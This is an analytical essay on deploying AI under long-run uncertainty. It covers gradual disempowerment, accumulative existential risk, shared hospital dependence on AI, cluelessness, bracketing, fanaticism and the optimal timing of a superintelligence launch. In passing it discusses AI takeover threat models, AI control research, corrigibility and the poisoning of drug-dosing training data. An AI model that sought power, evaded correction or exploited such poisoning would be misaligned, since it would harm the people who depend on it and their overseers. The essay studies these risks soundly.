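Suppose a hospital lets software clear scans without a radiologist for ten years. Its older radiologists retire, and its trainees never learn to read routine scans. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this loss of skill can begin before the software works well, because people who expect machines to take over a task stop learning to do it, which makes the takeover more likely. Going back would be slow and expensive for the hospital, but its dependence would not be permanent, because it could still hire radiologists from elsewhere or retrain its own.

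*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and no realistic means of restoring it will ever exist again. One hospital's dependence on its supplier falls far short of this standard. A government that relied on AI systems for its army, police and administration would be much closer, especially if nobody outside those systems could force it to change course.

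MacAskill proposes making commitments temporary, so that major new laws and institutions lapse unless someone renews them. His example is Intelsat, an international project to build a communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. A hospital could apply the same idea by signing a three-year contract and having its radiologists keep reading a sample of scans without the software. This would also protect patients if the software failed.

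### Many small adoptions

Dependence matters more when thousands of organisations become dependent at the same time. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI could contribute to existential catastrophe in this way without reaching human-level intelligence. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, which is something that might not be an existential risk itself but makes a catastrophe more likely or weakens our response to one. War between great powers is the usual example, because it could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. The table lists the main pathways they identify.

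| What AI affects | What could follow | Which existential risks could increase |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between states | An arms race, less cooperation and less care over safety | Nuclear war, engineered pandemics, misaligned AI |
| Governments' power over citizens | Cheap and widespread surveillance | A stable repressive regime |
| Companies' power over governments | More lobbying and weaker regulation | Any risk that governments have to manage |
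| Public information | Polarisation, disinformation and distrust | Pandemics, climate change, nuclear war |

In one of Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's examples, more than 2,000 US police departments each formed a partnership with Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera business. The footage may help each department solve crimes, but together the partnerships make surveillance by the state and a private company much more extensive. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not estimate how much any pathway adds to existential risk, and they largely set aside the ways AI could reduce it. Their analysis therefore leaves open whether current AI makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely overall.

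Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, develops a similar idea by contrasting two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes a sudden event that kills everyone or does irreparable damage. On the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions gradually makes society less resilient, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this process to climate change, in which each greenhouse gas emission seems minor.

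Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and insecure household devices give criminals a way to attack power grids. An AI-driven cyberattack then causes blackouts across three continents. Financial markets crash, disinformation worsens the unrest, and governments too distrustful to cooperate drift into war.

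Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or permanently losing its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. She also answers the complaint that such a complicated process is impossible to predict, arguing that its complexity is a reason to monitor many parts of society for early warning signs. She accepts that researchers still have to develop and test the models this would require.

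### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a form of accumulation that needs no triggering event. They argue that economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people. Economies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders.

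AI could weaken both kinds of influence by doing people's work more cheaply. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to firms that did not, and states would face similar pressure from rival states. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live off oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their people.

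"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that a remedy in one part of society can move the problem to another. If the state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. In the worst case, people would lose so much influence that they could not secure the land, energy and food they need to survive. This could happen even if no AI system sought power or disobeyed its instructions.

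An agency that automates welfare claims would contribute a little to this process. Its officials can currently complain when they notice a rule causing hardship, or use their discretion in an unusual case. Software that follows the rules exactly would remove that check from one programme. Kulveit and colleagues' argument holds only if the same thing happens across most of government and the economy, and people can't reverse the change once they notice it.

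This second requirement faces several objections. Jedlička argues that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes feedback that makes matters worse but ignores feedback that would slow the process. Past technologies provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke textile machinery in 1811–1812 to the rural workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to obtain rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways, which makes a loss of influence everywhere at once less likely.

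Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but suggest that a government with advanced surveillance and automated police could suppress it. Jedlička accepts that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived, so the historical record does not settle whether resistance would succeed. He also thinks resistance to AI could lead to serious social conflict. His objection makes a smooth decline less plausible, but does not show that the alternative would be safe.

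*How to Count AIs* (2026) gives a simpler reply, that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This is a strong point against the view that the process is already beyond control. But voting could achieve less if politicians came to rely on AI systems to draft, interpret and carry out laws. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mentions the related possibility that AI systems in ever more settings could make the world too complicated for people to understand and influence.

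A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that corrigible AI, roughly AI that people can correct or shut down, would solve the problem of gradual disempowerment. Whether it would be enough depends on what people ask such systems to do. A welfare agency could have software that accepts every correction and still, to save money, dismiss the officials who know when to correct it.

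Direct evidence is limited. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users might come away with false beliefs, let Claude make their moral judgments, or hand over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had given feedback on, moderate and severe cases appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people who give feedback may have changed. Users also rated the conversations with moderate or severe cases higher than average.

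The ratings are the most relevant finding for Kulveit and colleagues' argument. If people prefer systems that take over their decisions, companies competing for users have a reason to supply such systems. The study does not show that society as a whole is losing control. Sharma and colleagues distinguish a person who acts on a false belief from the permanent, structural loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

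### Local restraint or a common rule

Accumulation creates a collective-action problem, in which each organisation does what is best for those it serves and all of them end up worse off. Imagine a country with 1,000 hospitals. Each hospital can save two more patients a year if it stops employing radiologists to check its AI system and spends the money on other care. But if every hospital does this, nobody will be able to take over when the software fails, and there will be a 1% chance each year of a national failure that kills 300,000 patients, or 300 per hospital. Assume for now that each hospital adds an equal share of the risk.

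| | One hospital stops checking | All 1,000 stop checking |
|---|---|---|
| Patients saved each year | 2 | 2,000 |
| Added chance of a national failure each year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected deaths each year, nationally | 3 | 3,000 |
| Expected deaths each year, at each hospital | 0.003 | 3 |

A hospital that considers only its own patients will compare two lives saved with 0.003 lost and stop checking. Every other hospital will reason the same way, so each will save two patients a year but lose three in expectation. A rule requiring all of them to keep their radiologists would therefore save 1,000 lives a year.

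A hospital that cared equally about everyone's patients would keep checking even without a rule, since stopping would save two lives but cause three deaths nationally. This changes if the risk appears only after a certain number of hospitals have stopped. Suppose the number is 600, because until then the remaining radiologists could cover for the rest. If 900 hospitals have already stopped, one more hospital that keeps checking does nothing to reduce the risk, and two of its patients die as a result. If the hospital didn't know the threshold, the expected toll from stopping might again be about three deaths, but that estimate would rest on a guess.

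Restraint is harder still for companies, because customers can move to a rival that has automated more. Kulveit and colleagues argue that countries face a similar problem. If only some countries limited AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies could be those where people had the least influence. They therefore think such limits depend on international coordination and will probably be only stopgaps. MacAskill is somewhat more hopeful about agreements to slow AI development, because rival governments can observe each other over many years and respond to cheating, which makes cooperation easier than in a single encounter.

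*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that no single AI system causes a gradual loss of control, and that much of the work of managing it would have to happen after deployment, as society absorbs the technology. This also favours a common rule, since a regulator can collect information on how many hospitals have become dependent, which no individual hospital can see. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI to address the decisive risks.

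But a common rule also applies the regulator's mistakes to every hospital. If the true chance of a national failure were 0.5% instead of 1%, universal automation would save 2,000 patients a year and kill 1,500 on average, so a rule against it would lead to 500 more deaths a year. A regulator that is unsure of the chance of failure could require hospitals to report how often their staff overrule the software, and set a date for reviewing the rule.

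The case for a rule in this example does not depend on longtermism, since present patients' lives are at stake. Longtermism would greatly increase the stakes if the failure could be permanent, but the regulator, not the individual hospital, would still be in a position to act on them.

### Protective adoption

An organisation might also reduce long-run risk by adopting some AI systems sooner. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes delaying technologies that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it, much as governments support low-emission energy. Risk-reducing technologies may make a dangerous technology safer, defend people against it, or replace it with something less harmful. For example, an organisation could deploy AI that finds and repairs security flaws before criminals have AI systems that exploit them.

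This works only if someone can predict which technologies will reduce risk and can change the order in which technologies arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues think that both are sometimes possible, and that the approach can help even after a harmful technology has begun to spread.

In Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob argues that the US federal government is adopting AI more slowly than the private sector. If the gap grows, officials may be unable to oversee AI companies or respond to emergencies that AI causes. They might then rush to adopt AI during a crisis, with little time to test it. Vaintrob also warns that careless adoption could put unsafe systems into government or give outsiders a way to manipulate it.

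McAleese lists differential technological development among the actions that are robustly positive for reducing existential risk. That may be true of the principle, but it is often unclear which technologies it favours. AI helps people both carry out and detect cyberattacks, and a defensive system can itself be a target. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite research in which corrupting 8% of the training data for drug-dosing software changed the recommended dose by more than 75% for half of the patients.

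Protective adoption can also add to the risk of gradual disempowerment. A government that uses AI throughout its administration may respond better to a pandemic but become less dependent on its citizens and officials. The effect depends on how the government uses AI. A welfare agency could use it to look for errors in officials' decisions, which would strengthen oversight, or it could let AI decide claims and keep too few officials to check the decisions.

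This route is most credible for governments and for developers that can choose who gets a new model first, as Anthropic did when it gave cyberdefenders access to a version with fewer restrictions. Some hospitals could also contribute, for example by adopting software that detects unusual clusters of infections and reports them to public health authorities. It might give early warning of an engineered pandemic, and the hospital could test it on ordinary outbreaks in the meantime. The scan reader offers no comparable protection, so the case for deploying it depends on what it does for patients.

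## When long-run effects are unpredictable or very improbable

The hospital committee could not tell whether its scan reader would raise or lower the risk of extinction. Philosophers call this cluelessness, which means being unable to say whether an act's overall long-run effects are better or worse than those of an alternative. In 2000 James Lenman used it to object to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. He argued that we can foresee so few of an act's consequences that, if all of them count, we have almost no idea which acts are right.

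*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) gives an example of an act with unpredictable long-run effects. Johann Kühberger, a director of music at Passau cathedral, told his successor that as a boy he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

### Simple cluelessness

More ordinary acts also have effects that last for centuries. As Greaves explains in *Cluelessness* (2016), someone who stops to help an old lady across the road slightly delays other people's journeys home. A delay of a few seconds can change which sperm fertilises an egg, and so which child exists. Everything that child and its descendants do is then a consequence of stopping to help.

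Greaves rejects the idea that these effects shrink over time, since the number of people affected grows with each generation. She also denies that the good and bad effects will actually cancel. If 10,000 independent effects each saved or cost one life with equal probability, the average gap between lives saved and lives lost would be about 80. With a million such effects, it would be about 800.

The effects do cancel in expected value. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to an extra dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless, because the foreseeable effects alone then determine which option has the higher expected value. Software that reads scans will change the times of thousands of appointments, and therefore which children exist in the next century, but the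 hospital has no reason to expect that change to be for the worse.

This reasoning needs a principle of indifference, the principle that we should give equal probability to possibilities our evidence does not distinguish. Lenman objects that the principle contradicts itself. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know nothing about the colours of the covers. The probability that the book is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much lower if they are red, blue, yellow and so on. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle fails. But she argues that some narrower version must be right, because without one we could not give an unfamiliar coin a probability of one half of landing heads, or draw the usual conclusions from medical trials. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes her distinction between simple cluelessness and the more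 serious kind, and concludes that she underestimates the problem. The symmetry is hard to deny at least in the case of the appointment times.

### Complex cluelessness

Greaves finds a more serious problem in choices that meet three conditions:

- There are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of the first option would tend to be substantially better.
- There are some reasons to think the same of the second option.
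- It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is giving bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Foreign charities may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we have no justification for treating them as equally strong.

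Releasing a powerful AI model can meet all three conditions. It may make rivals hurry and neglect safety, as some people fear happened after ChatGPT. It may also reveal dangers while they are still small, giving researchers and governments time to respond. Evidence for the first effect is little help in estimating the size of the second.

Suppose a developer expects a new model to save 1,000 lives among its 100 million users by giving better medical advice. The developer's evidence about the long run is so limited that it supports many different probabilities. The table shows the two extremes, using Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the future population, 10¹⁴ lives.

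| Probabilities used | Effect of release on existential risk | Expected future lives | Users' lives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable to release | Lower by 1 in a million | +100 million | +1,000 | About +100 million |
| Least favourable to release | Higher by 2 in a million | −200 million | +1,000 | About −200 million |

Greaves explores the idea that someone in this position should keep every set of probabilities that the evidence allows, rather than settle on one. Mogensen combines this with the maximality rule, on which one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every set. Here neither releasing the model nor holding it back has the higher expected value on every set, so the developer may do either.

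This differs from a tie, in which saving one more user would make release better. Under the maximality rule, saving another 1,000 users would not change the result, because the least favourable total would still be about −200 million. The developer could still prefer a version that saves 2,000 users to one that saves 1,000 if their long-run effects were the same on every set of probabilities.

Mogensen applies the maximality rule to a donor choosing between malaria nets, which save a young child's life for about $4,500, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on a treat for a seriously ill child. He concludes that a donor who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the nets. He admits that the rule has faults. With three or more options, for example, it can permit one that is not the best on any set of probabilities.

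### The unawareness argument

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that the same problem affects every choice made for the good of the whole future. The source of the problem is unawareness, meaning that we fail to conceive of some of the outcomes that matter. DiGiovanni (2026), in a summary also titled *Cluelessness*, sets out three premises:

1. **Normative.** To justify preferring one act to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that idealised versions of ourselves, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
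2. **Conceptual.** If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no reason to expect this of either act, and no reason to expect a tie.
3. **Empirical.** Our understanding of any two acts is that coarse.

He concludes that impartial concern for everyone, wherever and whenever they live, never justifies preferring one act to another. Other reasons still apply, such as honesty, compassion and, presumably, a hospital's duties to its patients.

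*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues for the third premise. Even the outcomes we can name are vague. "Misaligned AI takes over" covers a future in which the AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips, and another in which it leaves humans 1% of the space it can reach. One reasonable assignment of probabilities might give the first future 80% and the second 20%, and another might reverse them. If the first future is worth nothing and the second is worth 10 units, the expected value of a takeover is 2 units on one assignment and 8 on the other.

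There are also outcomes that nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume the good and bad ones cancel out, because each one we discover should change our view of what remains undiscovered, and nobody knows by how much. The possibilities we have noticed are a poor guide to the rest, because we tend to notice those that interest us or that favour what we already want to do.

He tests the argument on AI control, research into keeping AI systems in check even if they have harmful aims. By his estimates, working on it could change the probability that such systems permanently take over by anything from −2 to +1 percentage points. It could raise the probability because it might make AI companies complacent. He stresses that he invented these figures and argues that no evidence supports a narrower range. Greaves and MacAskill disagree with him about how wide the range should be,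 and doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities would make AI safety spending worth as little as 0.001 lives per $100.

The argument doesn't support holding a model back as the safe default, because holding back also has unknown effects. To justify it on long-run grounds, a developer would need to know two things, and DiGiovanni thinks we know neither. The first is that the catastrophe it hopes to prevent is worse than whatever would happen instead. The second is that delay makes this catastrophe less likely without raising another risk, such as a war between great powers, by as much.

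### Acting on a best guess

Many longtermists reply that people should act on their best guess, however uncertain. Greaves describes a sceptic who holds that rational people simply settle on some probabilities and then apply expected value as usual. Among the critics DiGiovanni lists, Soares points out that we always have to choose something, and Lewis argues that our intuitions need only be slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose gives us no impartial reason to prefer either option, and that we have no direct evidence that intuitions about the whole future are better than chance.

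In the release example, a best guess does give an answer, but a modest change in the guess can reverse it. An executive who gives 30% weight to the least favourable probabilities and 70% to the most favourable should release the model, at an expected gain of about 10 million lives. A colleague who gives them 40% and 60% should hold it back, to avoid an expected loss of about 20 million. The 1,000 users would change the decision only if the weight on the least favourable probabilities differed from one third by less than about three millionths. An executive can therefore act on a best guess, but has no strong argument against a colleague whose guess is different.

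### Disputes about the empirical premise

DiGiovanni's summary invited objections, and the EA Forum published a selection of competition essays in reply during its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* in August 2026. Several essays disputed the empirical premise.

One objection is that the premise would also undermine ordinary decisions. Nobody can list everything that might follow from eating a sandwich, yet we eat sandwiches without suspending judgment. Likewise, if we can trust forecasts about next year's politics, then according to the objection we can put some weaker trust in forecasts about the far future. DiGiovanni had already answered a similar objection from Ngo. He accepts that the difference is one of degree, but thinks that ignorance becomes decisive once a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. The hospital's evidence fits this answer. Trials can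 show how well software reads scans, and later experience can show whether the trials were right, but nobody has a comparable record of predicting the effects of software on later millennia.

A second objection begins with a button that would certainly cause human extinction. Someone who values humanity's survival can surely justify not pressing it. The essay then moves in stages towards real choices: stopping a superintelligent AI that wants to kill everyone, stopping a group of hostile bioengineers, and eventually persuading the US government to take nuclear risks more seriously. Each act is more likely to backfire than the one before. The essay doesn't identify a real choice that is clear enough to act on, but it shows that DiGiovanni needs to explain why none is. Some decisions about releasing AI models seem almost as clear as the button. If tests showed that a model could help almost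 anyone make a pandemic virus, it would be hard to believe that the case for publishing it was as good as the case against. But the danger to people alive now would be reason enough to withhold the model, so the decision doesn't depend on longtermism.

Under the maximality rule, a single set of probabilities that ranks two options differently from the rest can make them incomparable. Another essay accepts wide ranges of expected value but objects to this all-or-nothing verdict, and suggests comparing the midpoints of the ranges. In the release example, the midpoint is about −50 million lives, which favours holding back. But if the least favourable estimate were an increase in risk of one in a million instead of two in a million, the midpoint would be +1,000 lives, which favours release. The method therefore depends heavily on the ends of the range, which the developer knows least about.

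### Bracketing

*The Cluelessness Horizon Argument*, also written for the competition, proposes that we decide by the consequences we can have some idea about and ignore those beyond a "horizon". In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and a colleague (2025) develop a more exact theory, in which decision-makers set aside, or bracket, the effects they are clueless about. The paper illustrates the problem with a simplified version of Mogensen's choice between charities.

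| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Child who wants a treat | Future people if resources run out | Future people if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Make-A-Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

Kollin and colleagues suppose that resources have a 30% chance of running out if the donor chooses Make-A-Wish, and somewhere between 30% and 80% if the donor chooses nets. Make-A-Wish then has an expected value of 6, while the expected value of the nets could be anything from −60 to 15, so neither is better overall. Under bracketing, the donor sets aside the future people, for whom the comparison is unclear, and chooses the nets because they are worth 10 to everyone else, compared with 1 for Make-A-Wish.

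The theory has two versions. Bottom-up bracketing considers each beneficiary separately, ignores those for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adds up the effects on the rest. Top-down bracketing looks for the largest groups whose combined interests clearly favor one option. They can give different answers. Suppose some new software would save one patient in a hospital's first ward. It would also save six patients in either the second or the third ward and kill ten in the other. Nobody knows which ward would benefit, and the probability that it is the second could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. The bottom-up version ignores the second and third wards and recommends the software, although it is certain to kill three more patients than it saves. The top-down version considers all three wards together and rejects it.

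Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because the bottom-up one can recommend an option that is worse whatever happens. The pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026) defends the bottom-up version in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, arguing that reasons to help come from individual people, not from totals. Both versions can also rank three options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Kollin and colleagues respond with a rule for sequences of choices that stops people who follow such a ranking from giving up value for nothing.

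They argue that bracketing favours near-term work over longtermist work. In the release example, bracketing would set aside the effects on future generations and leave only the effects on the 1,000 users. That would make the decision much easier, but the result depends on how the developer divides up the effects.

Suppose the catastrophe could come soon enough to kill everyone alive today. If the developer considers people one at a time, each user is better off with release, because the 10-in-a-million chance of being saved by the model's medical advice exceeds the largest possible increase in risk, 2 in a million. It is unclear whether release helps or harms everyone else, so both versions set most of them aside and recommend release. But Kollin and colleagues suggest that it may work better to consider regions of space and time than persons, since our choices affect who will exist. Consider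 a city of 8 million people that includes 100,000 users. In expectation, the model's advice would save one user, while the change in existential risk could save eight residents or kill sixteen. If users are spread evenly around the world, the overall effect on every city is unclear in the same way, so bracketing leaves no basis for a decision.

The objection that bracketing is arbitrary is therefore serious for a developer but matters much less to the hospital. If the scan reader saves ten patients in a city of a million, the effect on residents stays positive unless the software raises the risk of extinction by more than one in 100,000. Greaves and MacAskill expect a billion dollars of safety spending to lower the risk by that amount. Under bracketing, the committee should adopt the tool for the sake of its patients, whether it divides the effects by person or by city.

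### Fanaticism

Cluelessness is uncertainty about the direction of long-run effects. A different problem arises when someone knows the direction, but the probability of making any difference is tiny. On the main population estimate, a committee that maximised expected value would have to give up a tool that saves ten patients if it thought the tool raised the risk of extinction by one in 10²⁰.

Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit is better than any sure benefit. The main argument for it, which Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have examined in detail, uses a series of small steps. A 99% chance of saving 100 lives seems better than saving ten lives for certain. A slightly smaller chance of saving 1,000 seems better still, and so on, with each step multiplying the probability by 0.99 and the number of lives by ten. After 3,000 steps, the chance of saving anyone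 is below one in ten trillion. If every step is an improvement, and if "better than" is transitive, this last gamble is better than saving ten people for certain.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion must either reject a step or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Rejecting a step means holding that, at some point, a 1% cut in the probability of success matters more than any increase in the number of lives saved. Accepting the conclusion also creates a serious problem, because every decision could then depend on the most speculative arguments. Anyone who described a large enough catastrophe could stop the hospital from buying software, unless the committee was almost perfectly certain that the story was false.

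### Ignoring very small probabilities

An alternative is to treat probabilities below some cut-off as zero. In the 18th century, the naturalist Buffon proposed a cut-off of one in 10,000. More recently, the philosopher Bradley Monton suggested about one in two quadrillion for his own decisions. Kollin and colleagues distinguish this approach from bracketing because people can be clueless about effects that are quite likely.

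A cut-off creates its own problems. Suppose two scan readers are identical except that one has a one-in-20,000 chance of causing a fatal fire. Buffon's rule treats them as equally good, unless it lets ignored risks break ties. The result can also depend on how someone describes a risk. A one-in-1,000 chance of disaster is large enough to count under his rule, but an analyst could divide it into 1,000 scenarios, each with a one-in-a-million chance, and ignore them all.

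No cut-off is clearly correct, and the choice matters greatly to deployers. Buffon would ignore a change in extinction risk of one in ten trillion, the hospital's break-even point, but Monton would not. The developer's possible effect of one or two in a million is harder to dismiss. Greaves and MacAskill point out that it isn't fanatical to wear a seat belt, which guards against a risk of about one in a million on a long drive.

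The result also depends on which probability the deployer compares with the cut-off. Expert estimates of 1–10% for existential catastrophe from AI are far above either cut-off. If the rule applies to the probability of the catastrophe, the hospital cannot ignore it, and even a tiny change in that probability counts in full. The hospital can ignore the catastrophe only if the rule applies to the difference the hospital itself makes to that probability.

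However, applying the rule in that way can lead many organisations into a disaster that all of them had reason to avoid. In the earlier example, 1,000 hospitals stop employing radiologists to check their software, and each adds only one in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a national failure. Under Buffon's cut-off, every hospital would ignore its contribution, although together they would, in expectation, cause more deaths than they prevented.

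A regulator should therefore consider the hospitals' contributions to the risk together, since its one decision covers all of them. A single hospital does not control the others, but if it cares equally about everyone's patients, it too should count its share of the risk. It is less clear whose contributions to combine. The group might include every hospital in the country or the world, or everyone who uses AI, and the combined risk from a large enough group will exceed almost any cut-off.

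Pooling also requires knowing the direction of each contribution. In the radiologist example, each hospital that stops checking makes a failure more likely. If each hospital's effect on extinction risk could instead be anything from a decrease of one in ten billion to an increase of two in ten billion, the combined effect of all 1,000 could be anything from a decrease of one in ten million to an increase of two in ten million. The regulator would be considering a larger effect, but would be just as clueless about whether it was good or bad.

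## Weighing earlier benefits against the risk of catastrophe

Even if a developer knows that waiting would make its system safer, it still has to decide how long to wait, because people go without the system's benefits in the meantime. Philosophers and economists have modelled this choice, mostly for a single launch of superintelligent AI. Their answers range from launching immediately to waiting for millions of years. Much of the disagreement is about whose lives count and how long the future will last.

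### Maxipok and the value of delay

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, which he calls maxipok, that anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. It fits his 2003 claim that for a utilitarian, who wants as much total wellbeing as possible, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth delaying technological progress by more than 10 million years.

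This figure comes from the length of the future. Galaxies last for billions of years, so suppose an advanced civilisation could last for one billion, with every year equally valuable. Raising its chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 1 billion = 10 million years in expectation. Starting *d* years late costs at most *d* years, so

longest worthwhile delay = reduction in risk × length of the future.

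The acceptable delay is much shorter if humanity's future is short. In the 500-year future implied by a constant extinction risk of 20% per century, cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of five years. According to a summary of Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward*, rapid progress could restore the larger figure by making later centuries much better, but only if humanity also eliminated most of the remaining risk.

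Discounting has a similar effect. If welfare lost 3% of its importance each year, a billion years would be worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of only four months. Greaves and MacAskill reject this kind of discounting.

### Futures that are neither very good nor very bad

Maxipok treats all acceptable outcomes alike. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that this can lead to harmful decisions. They imagine that terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the risk but entrench authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted.

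They divide the effect of such a choice into two parts. If the future without a world government is worth 100, provided humanity survives, the parts are:

- **Existential impact:** the change in the probability of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the original value of the future, or 0.01 × 100 = +1.
- **Trajectory impact:** the new probability of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the change in the future's value, or 1 × −5 = −5.

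The world government therefore makes things worse by 4 overall, but maxipok favours it because the rule considers only the first part.

Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between. One reason to expect this is that any reasonably good civilisation might gradually approach the best possible one, much as a planet's gravity captures objects that come close enough. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is morally best and not care. Rival groups might also divide the resources of space and use them in very different ways, which would make a future of middling value quite likely.

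A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the argument, replied that the rule may still be a valuable heuristic even if the strict version is false. But it is a poor heuristic for deployments that mainly affect who holds power. For example, giving one government early access to a powerful model might influence who rules for a very long time without changing the risk of catastrophe.

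### Life expectancy with and without superintelligence

The 2003 calculation takes an impersonal view, which also counts future lives whose existence depends on our choices. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers what follows from a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist regardless of those choices. He leaves the impersonal analysis for later work.

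Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that shared our goals might cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence lowered everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

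(1 − *x*) × 1400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

That threshold depends on the size of the gain. If a successful launch raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, launching would be worthwhile only if the risk were below 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the threshold would be 67%.

### The best time to launch

Most of the paper concerns when to launch, on the assumption that safety research gradually lowers the risk. Bostrom uses three quantities:

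- *m₀* is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40.
- *m₁* is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1400.
- *r* is the rate at which safety research lowers the risk (about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year).

Life expectancy is highest if humanity launches as soon as the risk has fallen to

*p** = (*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*).

When the risk of catastrophe is above *p**, another year of research saves more expected life than people lose by waiting. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *p** is about 19%. If it falls by 50% a year, *p** is about 3%, because a short wait then reduces the risk much more. The table gives some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

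| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% | 50%, with 3% discounting | 50%, with discounting and life twice as good after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
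| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |

Very slow progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary, so the longest delays usually come in between.

The first row shows how discounting and quality of life affect the decision to launch. With a 3% discount rate, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 years, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. A 50% chance of 33 is worth less than a certain 18, so never launching is better. If life after launch is twice as good, the 33 becomes about 65, and half of that is more than 18, so launching is better. When the improvement in quality is large enough, discounting makes people want to launch earlier, because they are impatient for the better life.

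Bostrom also allows for people valuing each extra year less as their lives get longer. Few of us, for example, would accept a coin flip that either doubled our remaining years or killed us. Allowing for this lengthens most delays only slightly. The best launch date differs between people. Those who are old, ill or very poor have less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a later one, so giving extra weight to the worst off favours launching sooner.

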